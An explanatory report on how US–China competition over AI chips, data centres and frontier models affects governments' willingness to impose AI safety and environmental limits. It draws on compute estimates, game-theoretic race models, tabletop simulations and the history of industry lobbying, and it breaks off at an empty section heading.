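# How geopolitical competition over AI chips, data centres and models affects safety and environmental limits

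## What are governments competing for, and which limits are at stake?

Since the early 2020s, the governments of the United States and China have treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. They compete for specialised AI chips, the data centres that house them, the most capable models and the researchers who build those models. Governments in Europe and the Gulf also compete, but with much less hardware. Meanwhile, legislators, regulators and local councils have begun to set limits on the industry. Some limits cover how companies build, test and release models, while others cover data centres' pollution and their use of water, land and electricity. Many people suspect that the competition makes governments less willing to impose either kind of limit. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what the rivals want, how close the contest is and what each limit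 would slow down.

### From chip-making machines to models

A developer creates an AI model by training it, which means running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data. Each later use of the model takes more calculations. The industry calls this processing power *compute*, and it is AI companies' largest expense. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that disclose a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware and models.

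Very few firms operate at each stage of AI chip production. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known chips, which supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD design others, as does Huawei in China. The American designers rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. The most expensive part of a finished AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

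American export controls, which legally restrict selling a technology abroad, cut Huawei's access to TSMC and pushed it onto a separate manufacturing chain. Memory is its tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that the share would reach only about 11% even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028.

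The finished chips go into data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) rent their compute from companies like these. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing capacity, though, because it counts every site equally, whatever its size. Huawei's large AI site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

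Data centres also need power. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and by late 2025 AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and China together used about 70% of all data-centre electricity in 2024. Electricity is the part of the supply chain where China is plainly ahead. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

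Whether a rule causes delay depends partly on which link in the supply chain is scarcest. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout (the construction of data centres, chip plants and the power supply they need). New chip factories take years to build. A quicker data centre permit does little for a company that cannot get chips, but it may matter a great deal where power is short, because chips without a grid connection sit in warehouses.

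### How large is the American lead?

The United States has a large lead in compute by any measure, but the measures differ by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute and China about 10%, counting the chips China makes itself. Everyone else shares the remaining 18%. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which it can do because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, so the imbalance is growing. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18%, but many of those chips are weak. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's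 H100, the company's 2022 flagship, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

China's share of AI compute is even smaller when counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total, so including it would raise the 5% by about half. None of these figures includes the compute that Chinese developers rent in data centres abroad. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an advocacy piece from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts US computing power at "roughly 16 times" China's. That is closer to a ratio of owners than to the sevenfold ratio in the customs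 data.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much narrower and more disputed. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. It finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed American ones. It put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

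Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring the gap in scores rather than months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and China's DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days apart in December 2025, scored about 152 and 145 on Epoch's index. The difference was only 5%, but frontier models had been gaining about 15 points a year, so it amounted to six months of progress. The conversion also changes with the pace of progress. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found open-weight models from all countries trailing closed ones by 8 points, which now amounts to only four months. When progress speeds up, a steady lag in months can therefore hide a growing difference in what the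 models can do.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Late in 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, on an index whose method it had just changed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Epoch's estimate that two slightly older models were six to seven months apart, and suggests the lag could grow to nine. Six or seven months is a fair working figure for China's lag in late 2026.

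### The security language

National-security framing means presenting AI as decisive for a state's safety and power, so that urgency overrides ordinary policy trade-offs. The White House used some of this framing in the title of its 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*. A clearer example came on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In most industries, learning from a competitor's product in breach of its terms of use would lead to a private legal dispute, but here three security agencies took up the complaint.

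The race argument is the narrower claim that a given limit on AI or its infrastructure would make a country lose its lead over a rival. When Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. He had elsewhere put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts."

The race argument and the belief that AI is decisive for national power often appear together, but neither entails the other. An official who holds that belief might, for that reason, want stricter testing of American models or tighter protection against theft. A chamber of commerce can make the race argument about a zoning rule without any view on national security. Anyone who makes the race argument is also making claims that can be checked, such as how much delay the rule causes and whether that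 delay is large compared with a lead of six or seven months.

### Two kinds of limit

A safety limit is a rule or commitment that constrains how companies build, test or release AI models in order to reduce harm. National parliaments, American states and the European Union can write such limits into law, and companies adopt some voluntarily. Several governments tie their rules to compute, so a developer takes on duties when it trains a model with more than a set number of calculations. Safety limits mostly slow the late stages of development, by requiring a company to test a model before releasing it or to hold it back until a fault is fixed, though in principle they could also stop a training run from starting.

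An environmental limit is a rule on the pollution, energy, water or land use of data centres, power plants and chip plants, including any duty to review the impact before building. Far more authorities set or apply these limits. A national agency may set the air standard, a state may issue the permit that applies it, and a county or town may decide whether anyone can build on the site. Environmental limits slow the early stages of a project, before any chips are running.

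The difference in timing changes how each limit affects the race. A testing rule that delays a finished model's release by two months immediately shortens the developer's public lead by two months. A permit that arrives a year late affects only models that developers would have trained in that building after it opened, and perhaps not even those, if they can rent computing capacity elsewhere. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next county. A safety rule in a large market is harder to avoid, because the company wants to sell there. Evidence about one kind of limit therefore cannot replace evidence about the other. A government could drastically weaken its environmental reviews and tighten its model testing in the same year, so it would be a mistake to average the two into a single score for restraint, meaning the willingness to adopt, keep and enforce limits.

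### What would count as evidence

Rivalry between governments could speed up the AI buildout, weaken safety and environmental limits, do both, or do neither. It would only speed up the buildout if, for example, a government subsidised chip plants and kept every pollution rule, and it would only weaken limits if officials scrapped a rule that was delaying nobody. It would do neither if companies would have built just as fast for profit and officials would have refused the rules anyway. Rivalry can also lead to new limits. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres lend compute to Chinese customers, Tom's Hardware reports, and it is hard to imagine that restriction without the rivalry with China.

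If rivalry is driving the buildout, construction should run ahead of what commercial demand explains. One rough check counts against this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. If alarm about China set the pace, growth in compute should have sped up afterwards. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The check is weak, because with chips in short supply, extra urgency might raise prices without raising output. Still, the size of the buildout alone doesn't prove that rivalry caused it.

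A limit that officials dropped soon after a shock such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 model is better evidence that competition weakened restraint than one they had already promised to drop. It is more useful still to check whether governments that face the same companies and power shortages, but do not see themselves as contenders, relaxed their rules too.

Three factors other than rivalry could also explain the loosening of limits discussed throughout this report. The first is company lobbying. AI developers and data-centre owners save money when rules are lighter, regardless of competition with China. If lobbying is the main cause, exemptions should match what particular firms want, even where no lead is at stake. Second, governments that are short of electricity or favour coal and gas have their own reasons to speed up reviews of power plants. In that case, a new power station serving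 homes or a steelworks should get the same treatment as one serving AI. Third, some governments oppose regulation in general. They would loosen rules on cars, banks and farms as well as AI, even in years when nobody was worried about Chinese models.

These causes overlap. A lobbyist who wants a permit waived may talk about China because officials respond to it. Rivalry then contributes to the waiver, even though the lobbyist cares only about the permit. To judge how much rivalry mattered, a researcher would need to find out whether the same official had refused the same request before China was mentioned.

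## Why might rivalry make governments less willing to set limits?

People who expect an AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. On this view, the United States gains by pressing ahead if China holds back, and loses by holding back if China presses ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning and rejects it. It argues that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) may gain less than it hopes. It also argues that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

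The prisoner's dilemma can't by itself show that rivalry leads to racing, because its payoffs already assume that racing is each side's better choice. In more detailed models, whether the sides race depends on the cost of precautions, the size of the lead and the harm each side expects from losing. Most of these models describe companies rather than governments.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise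 causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ. The leader would like to be careful, but if its safety level s is too high, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ. That is also roughly its payoff, since it then wins with about that chance of success. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is how much less it values the other team's success than its own. Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, which leaves a disaster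 risk of 1 − Δ/e, or chooses full safety if Δ is at least e. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing only its own choice.

Capability and safety share one scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the headway that a team gives up by taking every precaution. If full precautions delayed a project by 30 months, a lead of 0.2 would be six months. Let e be 0.5. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and earn almost 0.4, against 0.3 for staying behind. At a safety level of 0.4 the temptation disappears, since overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2. The leader stops there, with a 60% risk of disaster. Other leads and enmities give these risks:

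| Lead, if full precautions take 30 months | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Δ = 0.1) | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 months (Δ = 0.2) | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 12 months (Δ = 0.4) | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In the model, the same six-month lead results in probable disaster if the rivals are bitter enemies, but in full safety if they hardly mind losing. National-security framing would affect the outcome by making officials mind losing more. An official who comes to see a Chinese victory in AI as a national catastrophe has moved from the right of the table to the left, although the technology and the lead haven't changed.

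Whether a lead is comfortable depends on how long the precautions take. China's lag of six or seven months is short compared with 30 months of safety work. But if full precautions took only two months, the same lead would give the American side time to take them all, however much it feared losing.

When every team knows every team's capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. With µ and e both set to 1, the average risk across randomly assigned capabilities is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the two-team risk falls to 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own. That finding doesn't hold in every model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a model by two of them and a colleague in which making capabilities public usually lowers the risk, except in very hostile races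 where cutting corners all but guarantees victory.

Enmity is easier to change than technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers a pledge by every team to give part of the prize to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's gains go to things the loser also values. If bitter enemies (e = 1) with a lead of 0.2 each pledged half the prize, and considered the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity would drop to 0.625 and the risk would fall from 80% to 68%. But the pledge has to be believable, and a winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

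These results all assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. But in *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips precautions saves money and moves faster, and it alone bears the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a game in which the careless player likewise bears the risk. Two careful players earn 59 points each. A careless player who meets a careful one earns 121.6 if nothing goes wrong, and the careful one gets 5.4. If players must be always careful or always careless, mutual care is stable only when carelessness carries at least a 51.5% chance of losing everything, while mutual carelessness is stable until that chance passes 92.1%. Between those two values, either pattern can last once it has begun.

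### Compute prices and the safety tax

In the first model, chance determines each team's capability. Real developers buy much of theirs, and governments influence the price through subsidies, tariffs and permits. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance may make a system harder to keep safe, and a parameter θ measures how much harder. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the extra cost or delay of building an AI system safely rather than carelessly.

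In this model, performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to a power β. Safety grows with the compute spent on it, raised to a power α, but falls as performance rises, and θ measures how steeply it falls. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of four to one) and cheaper compute leads it to double the compute it spends on both safety and performance, that chance falls to about 74% when θ is 2 and rises to about 83% when θ is 0.5.

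A government could therefore make AI more dangerous by speeding up the buildout, even if it repealed no safety rules. Whether this would happen depends on θ, which nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence on how performance grows with compute, but much less on how safety does.

They also ask which of two developers a subsidy should go to if the aim is to avoid disaster. Suppose one developer, the leader, turns compute into performance more efficiently than the other, the laggard. With a large safety tax, helping the laggard lowers safety because it narrows the gap, and two developers who are nearly level cut corners to get ahead. Helping the leader does less harm and sometimes improves safety, because a bigger lead leaves room for precautions, although with a very large safety tax the safest choice is to subsidise neither. With a small safety tax the advice can reverse,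 because both developers are willing to invest in safety and a subsidy to the leader pushes the laggard into cutting corners. That matters only if the laggard's system can also cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, helping the leader is better in almost every case.

A very large subsidy to one developer brings the risk close to zero, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend freely on safety. Smaller subsidies, however, can raise the risk. Policies meant to widen a lead, such as export controls, rest on similar reasoning, so a partly effective one could be worse than none. The near-zero result also assumes that the prize has a fixed size, because a developer that earned more from every improvement would keep pushing performance after its rivals had dropped out.

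Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more careful than its competitor often lowers safety, because the competitor responds by cutting more corners than the careful developer can make up for. This bears on the common argument that the more careful country ought to win. The subsidy reliably improves safety only under two conditions: the careful developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its competitor does, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. They checked these claims by solving their mathematical model at many chosen settings, but did not prove them in general.

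### When would competitors slow down?

Teams in the older models choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is below that maximum. If the more capable firm advances beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Until then, there is no such risk. Firms can race, which means going at full speed forever, or they can pace. When the firms are equally capable, pacing means advancing together no faster than safety research.

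A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowness offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. When the hazard is below the lower of these two amounts, lasting restraint is impossible and the firms race. When it is above the higher one, racing cannot continue forever, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the two amounts, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

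In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at hazards of 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years and the hazard is constant, these equal a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would drop to roughly 10% and 18%. Faster safety research reduces what firms give up by holding back, and so does patience when the danger grows as the race goes on. Firms that think the danger is small will race even if they trust each other completely.

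Secrecy makes restraint harder here. If firms keep new models in-house for six months before release and safety research moves at half speed, a firm that cheats can build a three-month lead before its competitor notices. Past a certain delay, cheating becomes too tempting and pacing breaks down, at least when the hazard is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, because their teams could use knowledge of a rival only to decide how far to cut safety, whereas these firms can use it to punish cheating. Any agreement between states would face the same verification problem.

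*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might shorten the takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, when three equal labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When a common rule has every lab use the same share of its compute for capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

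The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their compute to research, as in that example. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on another assumption, that each month of delay lets safety researchers learn things that protect later models. Without that learning, the labs would not slow down at all, whether they set their own pace or followed a common rule. The model also leaves out what the public would lose by waiting almost six years for better AI.

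The model is more useful for explaining why a lab refuses to wait. Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, and another 0.5 comes from the problem of shared danger, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the fear that a competitor will take the commercial prize. Competition accounts for 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk if Gan removes it from the model before the problem of shared danger, and 39% if Gan removes it after.

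A single lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Safety mandates also lose part of their effect because labs respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, making every lab raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary scheme of safety controls and audits, to leave the pace unchanged. A common rule that could delay the takeoff by at most a year would do somewhat better, leaving the risk at 47%.

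### Could self-interest lead states to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of losing control. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, how sure they are that superintelligence is possible, the winner's advantage (W) and the harm from uncontrolled AI (C). W runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing), and C is a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

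Enmity in the first model depends on these stakes. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, e = W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a state thinks losing control would be four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), its enmity is only 0.2, and the table above shows full safety for a six-month lead. Talk of national survival increases enmity by raising W, while warnings about losing control reduce it by raising C.

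Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. When C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When C is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. When C is in between, the states may face a trust problem, in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much a state's willingness to pause depends on the danger its leaders perceive. Two equal states compete for a winner-take-all prize worth 1, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins safely with probability 0.85 and suffers the loss C with probability 0.15, so it keeps to the pause only if C is above about 2.3. If its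 leaders put the risk at 5%, C must be above 9, and at 1% it must be above 49. Even above these thresholds, mutual racing remains stable, because a state that paused alone would lose the prize and still face the danger.

The 15% is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, based on surveys of AI researchers, and they acknowledge that it is uncertain. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. Signed statements and polls are weak evidence of the beliefs of the few officials who would decide on a pause.

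### Forty-three simulated races

Models assume that players calculate correctly, but people in role-playing games can make mistakes. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as AI advances towards being radically transformative, which would mean changing society as much as farming or steam power did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as many students. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

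No team delayed releasing the final technology because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Government teams mostly reacted to the most recent problem, and some that took strong early action on safety later turned to other goals. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them in secret. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the side that was ahead. The games that ended well usually involved early coordination between states, and sometimes a pause well before the final technology.

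The facilitators became more worried about war over AI and came to think that a good outcome often requires the sides to agree beforehand that each will keep its autonomy whoever wins. In the first model, such a guarantee would lower enmity. Players acting as the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government, but most players were European or American, so this mainly reflects how they see China.

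These games can't measure how real governments behave. The designers set conditions for winning and built the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early, so the rules partly explain why governments were slow. The facilitators who judged the players' moves had also helped to design the game, and they later reported what they remembered. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Players who press ahead risk only losing the game, and don't have to deal with courts, a legislature or angry neighbours. Above all, nobody ran the game without a rival country, so the players might have released the technology just as readily without one.

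### From companies to governments

Some differences between companies and governments ought to make governments more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own lost profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted society's losses. A government answers to the people who would suffer those losses. It can also bind all its domestic firms at once, which no company can do. An American developer's closest competitors are mostly other American developers, so a national rule that applied to all of them would end much of the contest that Gan describes. The foreign rival would become decisive only if the rule delayed them by more than the country's lead. Gan leaves foreign rivals out, so the model can't be used to find that point.

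Other differences push governments towards speed. A government may fear that losing the race means losing a war, where a company would lose a market, and this raises W. Governments may also doubt the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams know exactly how far each precaution lowers the risk. An official who puts the risk near zero sees no benefit in a safety limit, and would reject one that had any downside even if China had no AI industry. From outside, that official looks just like one who takes the danger seriously but feels forced to race, and the models can't be used to tell them apart.

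The formal models don't describe environmental limits well. Exhaust from a power plant beside a data centre harms the people who live nearby, whoever wins the race, and doesn't harm China. This is closer to the private risk in *To regulate or not*, except that the harm is fairly certain and moderate in size, whereas the models cover rare and ruinous disasters. Fear of a shared catastrophe gives governments no reason to keep such a limit. Local voters' anger protects it, but none of the formal models includes voters. A government that believed the race argument could give up clean air near a few sites long before it gave up anything it thought essential to survival.

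In most of the models, players are less careful when the contest is closer, at least where safety is expensive. If governments behave like the players, they are likely to loosen limits when a rival's AI models catch up and tighten them when their own lead grows. A government that loosened its rules just as quickly while its lead was growing would probably have reasons other than rivalry.

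## Who says limits would lose the race with China, and does the argument hold?

American companies were using the race argument years before ChatGPT. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the US Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. His prepared notes included the arguments that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He also told senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These rules concerned privacy and market power, not the safety of AI models.

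### The argument since 2017

American alarm had begun the year before, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One of those officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

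Defence companies then used the same warning to ask for contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, mainly asked the government to do more, such as increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chip-making equipment.

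Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 officials' concern shifted from anyone misusing advanced AI to China reaching AGI first. Biden administration officials believed they were in a race with China but still wanted safety limits. The administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and issued an executive order on AI safety a year later. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards and for America, not China, to lead.

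Companies told Congress that their work served the nation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that AI would bring grave threats to national security within two or three years. He also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

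Companies used the argument most broadly in March 2025, when they sent the Trump administration their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including faster data-centre construction, looser copyright rules for training data and more government purchases of AI. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models (preemption). Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to energy supply and deployment, but it also used the rivalry to argue for more oversight and wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

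According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, talk of an AI race grew from an occasional talking point into a settled position that companies and security officials used to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to argue for state support. It has since become an election theme as well. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to protect its competitive edge. The group's chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. A political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million. In August 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg again called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. The next month President Trump declared "WHOEVER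 WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, cites both statements.

### What can documents show about motive and effect?

*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws largely on the preprint, follows the story through advertisements, white papers, testimony and company submissions, and notes who moved between companies, foundations and government.

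Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Under Biden, people around Schmidt, Anthropic and the research organisations RAND and CSET thought AGI might arrive soon and wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, officials with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Peter Thiel and Scale AI wanted fewer rules, and several of them wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible. Trump's adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Nvidia likewise said that America wins by sharing its technology, which would include selling chips to China. Because the goal of winning can justify both banning chip sales to China and allowing them, it gives officials little guidance.

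Liu discloses that the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET and RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises people its funder has supported, so simple favouritism is unlikely. But the foundation works on catastrophic risks, and people who want AI safety rules benefit when readers distrust the main argument against those rules.

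These documents show who made the argument, when, and what they were asking for, but they are weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI may have cited China for every item on its list because mentioning China makes policymakers more receptive, or because its leaders believed that every item mattered to the race. Zuckerberg's notes are more revealing, because they show that he had the argument ready before senators had asked anything. There is also evidence that some people were sincere. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and people who keep returning to a subject when they aren't speaking on the record probably believe in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh allows for both motives, calling the race for global dominance largely a fiction and saying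 that many, though not all, of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it directly.

It is even harder to establish whether invoking China changes policy. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. But supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws invoked China in 2025, and Congress did not enact the ban. Trump revoked Biden's safety order on 20 January 2025, and a week later David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model had proved the revocation right. R1 can't have caused the revocation, because DeepSeek released the model on the same day that Trump revoked the order. Older fears about China may have contributed to the decision.

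### The argument from security

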